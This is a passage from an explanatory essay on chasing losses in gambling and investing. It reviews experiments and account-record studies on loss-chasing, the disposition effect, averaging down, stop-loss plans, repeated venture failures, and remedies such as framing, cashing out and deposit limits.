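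However, in a 2020 experiment with lottery tickets, Stivers and colleagues found that people chased their losses whether or not they had realized them, according to *A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024). Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that, when bets are fair, chasing emerges only over at least 27 rounds, far more than the four in Imas's game. People may not expect to chase their losses. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues found that people often plan to stop after losses and then carry on.

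The realization effect has some support from casino data. Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, analysed individual customers' slot-machine records from a casino in Switzerland. Customers took more risk as losses or gains built up within a visit, but after a losing visit they took less risk on the next one. Flepp and colleagues treat leaving the casino as the point at which a customer realizes the result. Leaving also gives people time to calm down, and a loss may leave them with less to spend on the next visit, so the records don't establish that realizing the loss caused the change.

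### Why the coin players retreated

The healthy volunteers in the coin game bet less often after losing, while Imas's participants with paper losses raised their stakes. The two games differ in at least three ways that might explain this. A volunteer in the coin game handed over each dollar before the toss, so she had already paid for every loss. The coin gave her an even chance of a modest win, whereas Imas's game offered a small chance of a large one. Once she was several dollars down, no single bet could win back all she had lost.

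The first difference could matter a great deal, because a loss-averse player who has lost $6 of her original $20 will take the next bet if she counts from the $20, but may refuse it if she counts from the $14 she has left. The volunteers behaved more like people who count from what they have left after each loss.

This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the volunteers accepted the first bet. Merkle and colleagues mention an older idea that a loss hurts more when it follows another loss. Their results give it some support. People who had paid out their losses staked 22 cents less in the last round than in the first, although a clean start should have brought them back to their original stake. But people with paper losses also staked less than in the first round, so some of this fall may have had nothing to do with paying.

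This account of the conflict is an inference from separate experiments. None of them varied the skew, the chance of recovery and the handing over of money independently in the same game. They also measured different choices. Shiv and colleagues recorded whether people made a fixed bet, and Imas recorded how much they staked.

### What chasing costs in an unfavourable game

In the $1 game and in Imas's die game, a player who chases is making a favourable bet. Commercial gambling almost always has a negative expected value, so there she pays for every attempt to get even. The total cost depends on how much she stakes along the way. Suppose a player is $100 down at an American roulette wheel and bets on red until she either gets level or loses another $100:

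| Stake on each spin | Chance of getting level | Average further loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 47.4% | $5.26 |
| $10 | 25.9% | $48.29 |
| $1 | 1 in 37,649 | almost $100 |

Small bets lose her more on average, though they look more careful, because she has to make many more of them and each dollar she stakes loses an average of 5.3 cents. With $10 bets, she will stake a total of about $918 before she finishes. Playing twice as fast also doubles her average loss per hour. She would lose nothing more by going home, but if she does chase, the single $100 bet is the cheapest way to do it.

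The value function explains the single large bet better than the long evening of small ones. If the player judged the $10 plan as a whole, she would reject it, because the one-in-four chance of breaking even would not make up for the risk of ending $200 down. She would value the plan at about −177, compared with −130 for accepting the loss. She would also refuse each $10 bet if she judged it separately. Slot machines may keep people playing for longer because each small stake carries some chance of a large prize. But people also keep playing for reasons this calculation leaves out, such as enjoying the game or mistakenly believing that a win is due.

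### Chasing as a symptom

The sociologist Henry Lesieur made chasing losses central to the study of compulsive gambling in the 1970s. Zhang and colleagues cite his 1979 account for the view that chasing marks the shift from recreational to disordered gambling and causes much of the financial harm, since someone who keeps betting against the house will keep losing.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists chasing losses as one of its criteria for gambling disorder, describing a patient who "often returns another day to get even" after losing money. Edson, Louderback and colleagues (2025) write in *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers* that chasing is the only one of these criteria that the manual does not also apply to addictions to alcohol and other drugs.

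People with a gambling disorder report chasing their losses more often than people with milder problems, but chasing is common in both groups. In a 2003 survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, 75.9% of people with a diagnosable gambling disorder said they chased their losses, as did 50.7% of people who had some symptoms but too few for a diagnosis.

The criterion is about returning on another day, but gamblers can also chase within a single session by raising their stakes, betting at longer odds, playing faster or putting off leaving. These behaviours don't always occur together. The sports bettors Xu studied chose much longer odds after a run of losses but also tended to stake less, so someone looking only at their stakes would have thought they were becoming more cautious.

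Zhang and colleagues cite field data in which people with self-reported gambling problems returned to gamble an average of 11.3 days after a loss, compared with 15.1 days for other gamblers. The difference could reflect chasing, but people with gambling problems may gamble more often in general and so return sooner after a win as well.

Clearer signs of escalation come from a 2009 study by Xuan and Shaffer, which Zhang and colleagues also describe. It followed 226 customers of a sports betting site who later closed their accounts because of gambling problems. These customers raised their stakes and lost more over their last three weeks, as the closing day approached. A comparison group who kept their accounts also lost money, but did not escalate in the same way. The researchers selected the first group for their gambling problems, so the study does not show how many people who raise their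 stakes go on to have problems.

### Ten million rounds of a dice game

Most research on chasing relies on gamblers' own accounts of their behaviour. Account records can show what they do after each result, and the largest sets do not fit the usual image of a gambler who keeps raising the stakes. *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) analyses 10.4 million rounds of Mystery Arena, an online game in which players arrange columns of dice to score points. The 2,713 players won about one round in five and could stake between 25 cents and €20 on each.

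The players were much more likely to leave after losing than after winning. Those the gambling company classed as highly involved stopped at 1.24 times their usual rate after a loss and 0.17 times their usual rate after a win. Less involved players showed almost the same pattern.

Highly involved players rarely changed their stakes, doing so after 1.9% of losses and 0.8% of wins. On average, they raised their stake by 0.6 of a cent after a win and left it almost unchanged after a loss. Some players may still have chased their losses, because the average could also be near zero if some raised their stakes sharply after losing and others cut theirs.

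Only speed changed in the direction expected if players were chasing losses. Players placed their first column of dice sooner after a loss than after a win, by 0.29 standard deviations among the highly involved and 0.35 among the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an urge to keep gambling. However, they had no neutral result for comparison, so players may instead have slowed down after winning.

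Some players may have stopped because they ran out of money, which can only happen after a losing round. Chen and colleagues could not see players' account balances, so they could not separate these players from those who chose to leave.

Looking only at the last round can also hide loss-chasing. Suppose a player is €50 down, wins €3 and plays on to recover the other €47. She is chasing her losses, but in this analysis she counts as someone who continued after a win. The Swiss casino study measured losses over a whole visit, which may be one reason it found more risk-taking after losses and the study of Mystery Arena did not.

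Banerjee, Noël and Chen (2025) studied streaks in the same game, using data from 4,308 gamblers and about 71 million rounds. As a losing streak went on, players became less likely to continue and reduced their stakes, but played at the same speed. An exploratory analysis suggested that players cut back both because they had less money left and because they expected the losing streak to continue, which is the reverse of the gambler's fallacy.

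The University of Michigan's *Casino gambling* used records from a casino's loyalty cards and found that the more often customers lost, the more they kept betting, until their losses passed a certain amount and they stopped. After a win, more than 95% of customers became less likely to play again, whereas players of Mystery Arena became more likely to continue. The two results may differ because of the games, the customers or the statistical methods, but neither supports a general rule about how gamblers respond to a loss.

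### Sports bettors and fantasy players

Even if the average gambler does not chase, researchers might be able to use betting records to identify the minority who do and see whether they come to harm. Edson and colleagues tested this with 36,331 customers of a sports betting site and 34,596 people who played daily fantasy sports, in which players pay to enter contests with teams of real athletes. After each losing bet, they measured how far the stake, odds and speed of the next bet exceeded the person's usual levels, counting any reduction as zero.

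The three measures were only weakly related. Among sports bettors, the correlation between raising stakes and seeking longer odds was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The highest correlation between any two measures in either group was 0.36.

The three measures were also only weakly linked to later losses. Edson and colleagues could follow 13,146 of the sports bettors for long enough to see whether their monthly losses grew. Losses tended to grow faster among bettors who had scored high on any of the measures in their first month, but this link disappeared when the researchers adjusted more fully for how much people usually bet. Among 23,642 fantasy players, they found no sign that chasers went on to lose more. They suggest that fantasy players may respond to a bad result by changing their strategy or playing less, because the game involves more skill.

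The measures were not much better at identifying people who later asked the site to bar them from gambling. Given two sports bettors, one who asked and one who did not, the best model would correctly identify the one who asked about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for fantasy players was about 70%, but only 137 of them had asked to be barred.

Weak results like these do not show that chasing is harmless. Edson and colleagues looked only at whether the previous bet had lost, not at how far behind a person was overall, and they could not see bets on other sites. Losing more each month is also an imperfect sign of harm, since some people can afford it. The researchers' institution receives funding from DraftKings, the company whose fantasy players they studied, though they state that no gambling company helped write the paper.

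The records rule out the simple picture that most gamblers bet more after a loss, and that those with the worst problems do so most. In Mystery Arena, the highly involved players reacted no more strongly to losses than the others, and their speed changed less, although heavy involvement is not necessarily a gambling problem. A rise in stakes after one lost bet is therefore poor evidence that someone has a gambling problem. It is also poor evidence of motive, because a person's account would look the same whether she returned the next day to get even or had always planned to play.

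## Losing runs in investing and in ventures that rarely succeed

An investor who owns a falling share faces a harder choice than the player. Nobody has told her the odds, so she has to estimate them, and the fall may be a sign that she got them wrong. Successive price changes may not be independent either, because prices sometimes trend and sometimes reverse.

Unlike the player's lost dollars, her purchase price matters to her decision because it changes her future tax bill. Suppose she paid $50 for a share that now trades at $30, and she pays 20% tax on her gains. If she sells, she can set the $20 loss against a gain elsewhere and save $4 in tax, so selling is worth $34 to her. If the share had risen to $70, she would owe $4 in tax when she sold it and keep $66. Tax therefore gives her a reason to sell losers sooner than winners.

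### Is a fallen share due to recover?

If a share's price changes were independent, six bad months in a row would not make a good seventh month any more likely. An investor who expects a rise because the share has fallen for so long is committing the gambler's fallacy. There may still be other good reasons to expect a rise. Someone who expects a broad share index to earn more than cash over the long run should usually still expect that after a fall, but the fall is not her reason.

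A fall in a share's price can also be evidence about what comes next, but whether it points to further losses or a recovery depends on the period. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman found in 1993 that American shares that had done badly over the previous three to twelve months tended to keep lagging for some months more. Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler had found in 1985 that shares that had done worst over several years beat the previous winners by about 25 percentage points over the next three years.

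These are averages over many shares, so an investor can infer little from them about a particular company, which may go bankrupt. To turn "it will come back" into a forecast, she would have to set a time limit and check how often similar shares recovered within that time, including those that no longer trade.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

Many investors tend to sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which is the reverse of what tax law encourages. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named this the disposition effect in 1985. Terrance Odean published the best-known measurement of it in 1998, using the trading records of a discount broker's customers from 1987 to 1993. Ignatius (1999) summarises Odean's work in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*

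For each day a customer sold a stock, Odean sorted every stock in the account by whether it was at a gain or a loss and whether it was sold or kept. A customer who held five winners and five losers that day and sold two winners and one loser realized 40% of her gains and 20% of her losses. Counting sales alone would be misleading, since investors in a rising market have more winners to sell.

Across all the accounts, customers realized 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses, so they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a winner as a loser. In December, with the tax year about to end, they instead realized 10.8% of gains and 12.8% of losses. According to a 1984 analysis by George Constantinides that Ignatius cites, an investor who faces trading costs and a single tax rate should sell more and more losers as the year goes on. The December figures therefore make some sense,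 but the preference for selling winners during the other eleven months is harder to defend.

Over the following year, the winners that customers sold did 3.4 percentage points better than the losers they kept. If customers kept their losers because they expected them to recover, they were wrong on average. Odean also found that neither trading costs nor a wish to rebalance their portfolios explained why customers tended to sell winners and keep losers.

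This does not show that the investors kept losing shares because selling would hurt. If that were the reason, we might expect selling to rise sharply as soon as a share moved from a small loss to a small gain. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found little sign of such a rise. They also found that investors who had held a share for a short time were much more likely to sell it after a big loss than after a small one. A large move in either direction may make people reconsider what a share is worth. The disposition effect is well supported as a description of what investors do on average, but its cause remains in dispute.

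### Buying more of a falling share

Some investors go further and buy more after the price falls, which is called averaging down. Suppose someone buys 100 shares at $50, the price falls to $30, and she buys another 100. Her average cost is now $40, so the price has to rise by only a third for her to break even, instead of by two-thirds.

The lower break-even price is not a reason to buy more shares. Her first 100 shares are down $2,000 whether or not she buys more, and the new ones will gain or lose as much as they would for someone who had never owned any. She would break even at a lower price only because she had put another $3,000 at risk.

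Averaging down can still be sound if the share has become a better bet. Suppose she first bought because she thought a share would be worth $60 if the company was healthy and $20 if it was failing, and she saw an 80% chance that it was healthy. A share was then worth $52 to her on average. At $30, a share is a good buy as long as she still thinks the company has more than a 25% chance of being healthy.

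How far her estimate should drop depends on how much more likely a fall this large is at a failing company than at a healthy one. If it is four times as likely, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate from 80% to 50%. A share is then worth $40 on average, and she should consider buying more. If it is sixteen times as likely, her estimate should drop to 20%. A share is then worth $28, so she should sell the ones she has.

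She can leave the past out of the decision by asking whether she would buy the shares today at this price if she owned none. If not, she should usually sell, though tax and trading costs can justify exceptions because they make selling a share different from never having owned it. She also has to ask how many she would buy, because even a good share can become too large a part of her savings.

The test works only if she answers honestly, which may be hard if the money she has sunk makes her more hopeful. She can guard against this by writing down, when she first buys, what would show that the company was failing.

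### Plans to stop and what people did

Traders often try to decide in advance when to sell by placing a stop-loss order, which sells a holding automatically if its price falls to a chosen level. A take-profit order does the same after a rise. For a 2025 study in the *American Economic Review*, Heimer and colleagues obtained records from an online broker that required customers to set both limits whenever they opened a position. Customers could later move the limits or close the position by hand, so the records show both what they planned and whether they kept to it.

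The data covered 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries between 2013 and 2015. Of these traders, 46% most often set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, 32% most often did the reverse, and 22% most often set the two limits at equal distances, which was the broker's default.

Traders most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning one by selling by hand before it reached the gain limit. When they opened the median position, the gain limit was 3.9 percentage points further away than the loss limit, after allowing for borrowed money. By the time they closed it, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit. They closed fewer than 40% of positions at a loss, but those losses were much larger than the gains.

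These traders were unusual. Most bet on currencies, the median position was a hundred times the money the trader had put in, and half of all positions lasted less than four hours. The traders may also have changed their limits because they had learned something about the market. To rule that out, Heimer and colleagues ran experiments with 2,621 participants in total, using a gamble whose odds everyone knew.

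In the main experiment, 295 people could bet 50 cents at a time on a fair toss that would either double the money or lose it. One group could bet only once. A second could bet up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked. A third could also bet up to 26 times, but first had to set the gain and loss at which they would stop, and the computer enforced those limits.

Among people in the third group who chose to play, 84% set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, and only 7% did the opposite. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. In the second group, by contrast, people were free to decide as they went along, and those who had lost the first toss were roughly 20 to 27 percentage points more likely to be still playing over the next several rounds than those who had won it.

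A game of two $1 tosses shows what this reversal does. Each plan below breaks even on average:

| Plan | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Stop after a loss, go on after a win | 25% chance of +$2, 25% of $0, 50% of −$1 |
| Stop after a win, go on after a loss | 50% chance of +$1, 25% of $0, 25% of −$2 |

People chose something like the upper row in advance but ended up with something like the lower one. Heimer and colleagues think prospect theory explains this best. On that account, people are attracted by the small chance of a big win before the game and by the chance of breaking even after a loss.

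Some participants seemed to know that they might not keep to a plan. Of the 99 people whose limits were binding, 94 chose to play, compared with 81 of the 99 who had no limits. The entry rate for the single bet was at least 20 percentage points lower than in either of these groups. In a follow-up, telling people that no plan could raise their average winnings did not change how many played. Asking them to decide whether to play before they wrote the plan also made no difference, so the effort of planning had not acted as a sunk cost.

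Another experiment compared binding limits with limits that people could ignore. Its 149 participants set their limits before learning which kind they had. They were about equally willing to play with either kind, but 80.7% of those who reached a non-binding limit kept betting. People seem to have found the non-binding limits reassuring even though these did very little to restrain them.

A European rule requires brokers and wealth managers to tell clients when a portfolio has fallen 10% since the start of the quarter. Heimer and colleagues think this rule could create the same false comfort, with clients taking on more risk because they expect the warning to make them stop. The experiments make this plausible but did not test the rule itself.

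This does not mean that everyone should stop early after losing. The experimental gamble was fair, so people who broke their plans lost nothing on average, though they took a kind of risk they had not wanted beforehand. In the $1 game, a binding six-dollar loss limit would force a player who lost the first six rounds to quit a favourable bet, giving up $3.50 on average. A loss limit is more useful where the odds are poor or uncertain, as they are for most people who trade currencies with borrowed money.

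### Leaving the market after a fall

Other investors, like the healthy volunteers in the coin game, respond to losses by giving up on a bet that may still be good. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel studied this using American household surveys that began in the 1960s. For each person surveyed, they calculated the average return on shares over that person's life, using the data to estimate how much weight to give recent years.

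Gorman (2009), in *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, reports that households at the 90th percentile of lived returns were about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than households at the 10th percentile. This gap is large, since only 28.5% of households owned shares over the period. Malmendier and Nagel (2009), in *Depression Babies*, found that recent returns mattered most, but that returns early in life still had an influence decades later. For example, young households were less likely to own shares in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s.

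The published version of *Depression Babies* adds that people who had lived through low returns were also more pessimistic about future ones, so they may have been learning from experience, as the player does when she doubts the coin. But the records of earlier decades are available to everyone, so people should give no special weight to returns from their own lifetimes. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who consult those records should make similar forecasts.

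More abrupt exits are rarer. Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, examined the accounts of 298,556 American households between 2003 and 2015. They counted a panic sale when the value of a household's risky assets fell by at least 90% in a month and sales accounted for at least half of the earlier value. About 9% of households did this at least once. Roughly 1 in 1,000 did so in a normal month, and even in October 2008, the worst month of the financial crisis for such sales, only about 1 in 320 did.

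The steady rate in calm months suggests that some of these households were not panicking but needed the money for something else, and 43% of the portfolios held less than $20,000. However, the sample left out households that no longer had an open account at the end of 2015.

Many sellers soon came back. Of the exits that ended with the household coming back, 58.5% lasted between one and five months. But after 30.9% of the panic sales, the household had not come back by the end of 2015. Some of those sales happened shortly before then, so a few of these households may have come back later.

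Whether selling paid off depended on when people sold and how long they stayed out. Elkind and colleagues estimated that someone who sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further loss of about 17%. Someone who stayed out for more than 34 months would have done better by holding on, because prices had recovered. Staying out was expensive for people who sold after the market reached its low in March 2009.

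Confidence does not seem to prevent panic selling. People who described their investment knowledge as excellent were about twice as common among the crisis sellers as among all investors. They may have held riskier portfolios, so this does not show that knowledge causes panic.

A fall in share prices can be a good reason for an investor to change how much she keeps in shares, because it leaves her with less money. A retired person who lives on her savings may have to hold more cash once those savings have shrunk. But an investor with less money doesn't always need to sell. Suppose someone with $100,000 wants to keep 60% of it in shares and the rest in cash, and share prices fall by a third. She now has $40,000 in each. To get back to 60% of her $80,000, she should buy another $8,000 of shares. She then has $48,000 in shares, which is less than the $60,000 she had before the fall, just as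 a Kelly bettor stakes less after a loss.

### Ventures that usually fail

An investor with a diversified portfolio of shares can expect gains in most years, but other good bets usually lose. For example, a venture with a 10% chance of returning 20 times its cost, and otherwise nothing, fails nine times out of ten. Yet it returns an average of 0.1 × $20 = $2 for each dollar invested, which makes it a much better bet than the coin.

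The probability that twenty independent ventures of this kind all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Someone who backs 100 of them over a career has a 78% chance of having twenty straight failures at least once. Because she should expect such a run before she starts, it would be a poor reason to stop.

Twenty failures still count for something if she is unsure of the odds. Suppose she is 90% confident that such ventures succeed 10% of the time, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is only 2%, which would return just 40 cents on the dollar. These are her results after a run of failures:

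| Failures in a row | Chance of this if 10% succeed | Chance of this if 2% succeed | Her confidence in the 10% rate | Average gain per dollar on the next venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 90% | 84 cents |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 79% | 67 cents |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 62% | 39 cents |
| 30 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 6 cents |
| 32 | 3% | 52% | 37% | −1 cent |

Here it takes thirty-two losses to make the next bet unfavourable, compared with only seven for the player who was 90% sure that her coin was fair. A failed venture is weak evidence about the success rate because failure was likely at either rate, whereas a single success would be five times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

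She also needs enough money to keep investing until a venture succeeds. If she puts $1 million into twenty ventures at $50,000 each, one success returns the whole $1 million. She has a 12% chance of losing everything, a 27% chance of breaking even and a 61% chance of making a profit. If she put the same money into five ventures at $200,000 each, her average profit would be the same, but she would have a 59% chance of losing everything. The Kelly fraction for such a venture is only 5.3% of her money, although the average return is 100%.

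In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky wrote that his organisation, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He compared this with venture capital, where a few very large successes pay for many failures.

With this approach, however, a bad grant-maker's record may look much like a good one's. If each of a funder's projects has a 2% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that twenty in a row will fail, and the funder can truthfully say that most ambitious projects fail. Failures may also be correlated, for example when many of a funder's projects rely on the same mistaken idea. The chance of a long run of failures is then higher than 12%, and further projects of the same kind will add little new evidence about the funder's judgment.

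A funder can learn more from how the projects failed than from how many did. It can check whether the teams carried out the work, whether the early results matched what it expected, and how often similar projects have succeeded for others. If eighteen of twenty projects failed for a reason the funder had dismissed in advance, it should doubt its estimates well before the thirty-second failure.

Expecting most projects to fail also doesn't justify paying to finish each one. Suppose a funder has spent half of the $50,000 budget for a project that would be worth $1 million if it succeeded. Spending the other $25,000 is a good bet only if the chance of success is still above 2.5%. If early results have cut that chance from 10% to 5%, the funder should carry on, because the remaining $25,000 would bring an average return of $50,000. If they have cut it to 2%, the average return would be $20,000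 and the funder should stop, even if this would be its twenty-first failure in a row.

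## Methods for keeping past losses out of the decision

The funder with a half-finished project had only to ask what spending the remaining $25,000 was likely to bring in. A player who has just lost can simplify her decision in the same way by asking herself four questions before the next bet:

1. Would I take this bet if I had just arrived with the money I have now?
2. Has anything changed my estimate of the odds?
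3. What stake does my rule give for this balance?
4. Am I betting for what the next bet is worth, or to get even?

For the player who is six dollars down, the answer to the first question is yes, because a newcomer with $14 would gain an average of 25 cents from the bet. The answer to the second is no, because she knows the coin is fair. The game fixes her stake at $1, well below the $2.33 given by the Kelly fraction, so she should bet.

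The fourth question is the hardest to answer honestly. She can test herself by imagining that she is six dollars ahead with fourteen rounds to go. If she would want to stop, she is probably betting partly to get even. That motive doesn't make the next bet any worse, but it might lead her to keep betting if the terms changed.

If tails paid only $1.50, she should stop at the first question. If she suspected the coin was biased, the second question would matter most, and she would have to count her wins as well as her losses. She should then revise her estimate of the odds and return to the first question.

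The advice to keep going after losses applies only to bets that are favourable and affordable. Commercial gambling is normally unfavourable because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, its products have a house edge by design. Continuing to play therefore makes the likely result worse. Someone who bets $1 a spin on red at an American roulette wheel has about a one in four chance of being ahead after 100 spins, and less than a 5% chance after 1,000. Someone who makes the favourable $1 bet 1,000 times is almost certain to be ahead.

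The wording of the first question may itself help, because it presents the bet as a choice between two options. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) compares two versions of a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. Researchers asked people whether they would play it, and 45% said yes. When other researchers asked people to choose between the same bet and $0 for certain, 78% chose the bet.

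However, the effect depends on how the question is worded and how the amount is displayed. Ert and Erev offered students an even chance of winning or losing about $2.70 in Israeli money, in a gamble they might play for real. When the amount appeared as 1,000 agoras, 32% agreed to play when asked whether they would, and 49% chose the gamble when asked to choose between it and a certain zero. When the same amount appeared as 10 shekels, about half took the gamble with either wording.

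### Showing the whole series

In *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992), Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky found that people sometimes rejected a single gamble but accepted a series of them. But when one gamble stood out from a larger set, people tended to judge it alone. Physicians also chose differently when they considered one case at a time than when they considered the broader picture. A painful loss may make the next bet stand out in the same way.

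Benartzi and Thaler tested a remedy in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999). Many people who turned down a series of favourable gambles accepted it once they saw the chance of each possible total. For the player with $14 and fourteen rounds left, the totals look like this:

| Wins in 14 rounds | Chance | Final balance if tails pays $2.50 | Final balance if tails pays $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3% | $7.50 or less | $4.50 or less |
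| 4 or 5 | 18% | $10 or $12.50 | $6 or $7.50 |
| 6 or 7 | 39% | $15 or $17.50 | $9 or $10.50 |
| 8 or 9 | 31% | $20 or $22.50 | $12 or $13.50 |
| 10 or more | 9% | $25 or more | $15 or more |

She will probably finish with more than the $14 she has now if she plays for the usual prize, but she has only a 9% chance of doing so with the smaller prize. The table therefore gives her a reason to play the good game and leave the bad one.

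Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, found that such displays make people more likely to choose a favourable series of gambles and less likely to choose an unfavourable one. They asked 144 people online to choose between series of gambles and certain amounts. The favourable series gained $6 on average, and the alternative was a certain gain of $3. The unfavourable series lost $4 on average, and the alternative was a certain loss of $2. When the researchers described the gambles only in words, 34% chose the favourable series and 42% chose the unfavourable ones. When they showed the chance of each total, 72% chose the favourable series and 8% chose the unfavourable ones.

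Most of these displays left out any total with less than a 1% chance, which made the favourable series look slightly safer than it was. In the smaller-stakes version, 77% of people accepted the series when shown the shortened display, and 65% when shown the complete one. Even 65% is about twice the share who accepted it when it was described in words, but an accurate display should include the rare losses.

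In a second experiment, Webb and Shu gave each of 291 people one of three descriptions: the words, the totals, or a picture with a separate block of coloured dots for every round.

| Description | Chose the favourable series | Chose the unfavourable series |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 63.0% | 41.7% |
| Words and a picture of every round | 53.0% | 44.9% |
| Chance of each total | 77.5% | 12.0% |

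The picture made no significant difference compared with words alone. Reminding a player that she has many rounds left may therefore do little unless someone also works out the possible totals. For favourable bets, showing the totals helped less than in the first experiment, where each person saw both kinds of description.

The remedy is less reliable when people invest in real assets. Benartzi and Thaler found that showing workers simulated 30-year returns instead of one-year returns raised the share of retirement savings they put into stocks by 19 to 41 percentage points. Beshears and colleagues tried a milder version with 597 American adults, who each divided $325 among four real mutual funds and received whatever their investment was worth a year later. Some saw past one-year returns and others saw past five-year returns.

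The five-year graphs raised investment in American shares by 4.2 points but lowered investment in international shares by 6.2 points. Total investment in shares did not change significantly. International shares had produced very high returns in some single years, which looked less impressive when averaged over five. Showing people either graph raised their total investment in shares by about 10 points compared with showing them none. Past returns can influence investors, but averaging those returns over longer periods does not always make a risky investment look better.

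### Deciding less often

Another way to keep one loss from standing out is to decide on several bets at once. In Gneezy and Potters's experiment, the people who took more risk both decided and saw their results less often. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) reports two large studies that varied the two separately. Risk-taking depended on how often people decided, not on how often they saw results.

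If that is right, the player would gain more by committing to all fourteen rounds now than by looking away while the coin lands. But looking less often may help in some settings. Larson and colleagues found that it helped currency traders who could trade at any time.

Committing to a batch of bets makes sense only when the odds are known or the batch is short. Someone who doubts a coin's stated odds needs to be free to stop if the results suggest that the bet is unfavourable.

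### Cashing out and starting again

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to get gamblers to treat earlier losses as settled. Imas had found that people took less risk after paying their losses in cash, and Zhang's trial used an online version of that procedure with 689 people in Canada and the United States who had gambled in the past year. The researchers used a standard questionnaire to divide participants into people without gambling problems, people at risk and people with gambling problems.

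Each participant deposited an imaginary $10 on a simulated gambling site and made nine bets, staking between 10% and 90% of their balance each time. Each bet had a one in three chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues describe the bet as unfavourable, which implies that a win returned 2.5 times the stake in total, for an average loss of about 17 cents per dollar. The program fixed the results so that everyone lost five of the first six bets.

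After the sixth bet, all participants saw their balance and how much they had lost. About half, chosen at random, then had to withdraw their money and deposit it on a second site, with a new name and background colour. The others stayed where they were. The researchers measured how much the share of the balance that people staked changed between the sixth and seventh bets. The table shows the difference that cashing out made, in percentage points of the balance:

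| Group | People | Effect of cashing out | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gambling problems | 227 | −6.9 | −12.8 to −1.0 |
| At risk | 239 | −1.9 | −9.0 to +5.1 |
| Gambling problems | 223 | −5.5 | −14.1 to +3.0 |

Among people without gambling problems, those who cashed out lowered their stakes on average, while those who did not raised them. In the other two groups, cashing out made no significant difference. People in these groups lowered their stakes on average whether or not they had cashed out, so there was little loss-chasing to prevent.

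Cashing out may also help people with gambling problems. The estimated effect among them was almost as large as in the first group, but much less certain, and the differences between the groups were not significant. A larger trial might find an effect in all three groups, or in none.

It is also unclear why stakes fell. Zhang and colleagues expected people to disregard the loss and treat the new balance as their starting point. Later, about 64% of those who had cashed out remembered that balance correctly, compared with 38% of those who had stayed, but people who remembered it did not change their stakes significantly more than others did. The trial also used imaginary money and measured only the first bet after the switch, so it can't show whether the effect would last through an evening of real gambling.

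Gambling sites could make it easier to take money out. Some highlight the deposit button while hiding the withdrawal button in a submenu, or refuse to pay out small balances. Zhang and colleagues suggest making both buttons equally prominent and allowing immediate withdrawals.

Cashing out is a poor remedy for someone who abandons good bets, because it encourages caution whatever the odds. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Meyer and Pagel in which investors forced to realise their losses were less likely to reinvest the money than investors with paper losses. That reluctance could keep someone out of a good investment as well as a bad one.

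### Rules for stakes and stopping

A player can also decide her stakes and stopping point before she has lost anything. She might stake a small fixed amount or a fixed share of her bankroll, no larger than the Kelly fraction. Her rule should cover what to do after a loss, since a player who has to work out a new stake while upset may find a reason to raise it. But a rule alone may not be enough. Atanasov and colleagues showed people the exact Kelly stake before each bet, but people followed it only in part.

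A good stopping rule depends on evidence about the odds or on how much the player can afford to lose. With the coin she suspected was biased, she could decide in advance to leave if she lost the first nine tosses, because by then even the chance to learn more would not justify another bet. If she has $20 to spare and needs the rest of her money for rent, she should stop when the $20 is gone, however good the next bet is.

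A rule to stop after three losses in a row isn't justified when a player knows the coin is fair and has money left, because she would be stopping only because losing is painful. In the $1 game, about 77% of players who followed this rule would leave before the twentieth round. On average, players would miss between eight and nine rounds and give up $2.16, slightly more than the healthy volunteers gave up by sitting out rounds.

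If tails paid only $1.50, the same rule would save the average player $2.16, but never starting would save her $5. When the odds are unknown, three losses might be a sensible signal to pause and ask the four questions again.

The player also needs a way to make a limit hold. In an experiment by Heimer and colleagues, most people who reached a limit they could ignore kept betting. She could bring only the money she can afford to lose, or give someone else control of the rest.

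### Limits in online gambling

Online gambling companies offer two main kinds of limit. A deposit limit caps the money a customer can move into an account, and a loss limit caps how much she can lose over a period such as a month. Both can reduce the harm from an unfavourable game, but only if they are low enough to restrict her gambling and she can't easily get around them.

*Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of records from 47,000 customers of bwin, a sports betting company that capped deposits. Only 160 customers, or 0.3%, ever exceeded the caps. They made more and larger bets than other customers, and their gambling became slightly worse afterwards. The study had no comparable group without caps, so it can't show what those customers would have done otherwise.

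Voluntary limits are hard to evaluate because the people who choose them may already be more careful than others. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning new customers of a Finnish operator to receive either a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. Customers could choose a limit of any size. The prompt did not reduce their later losses.

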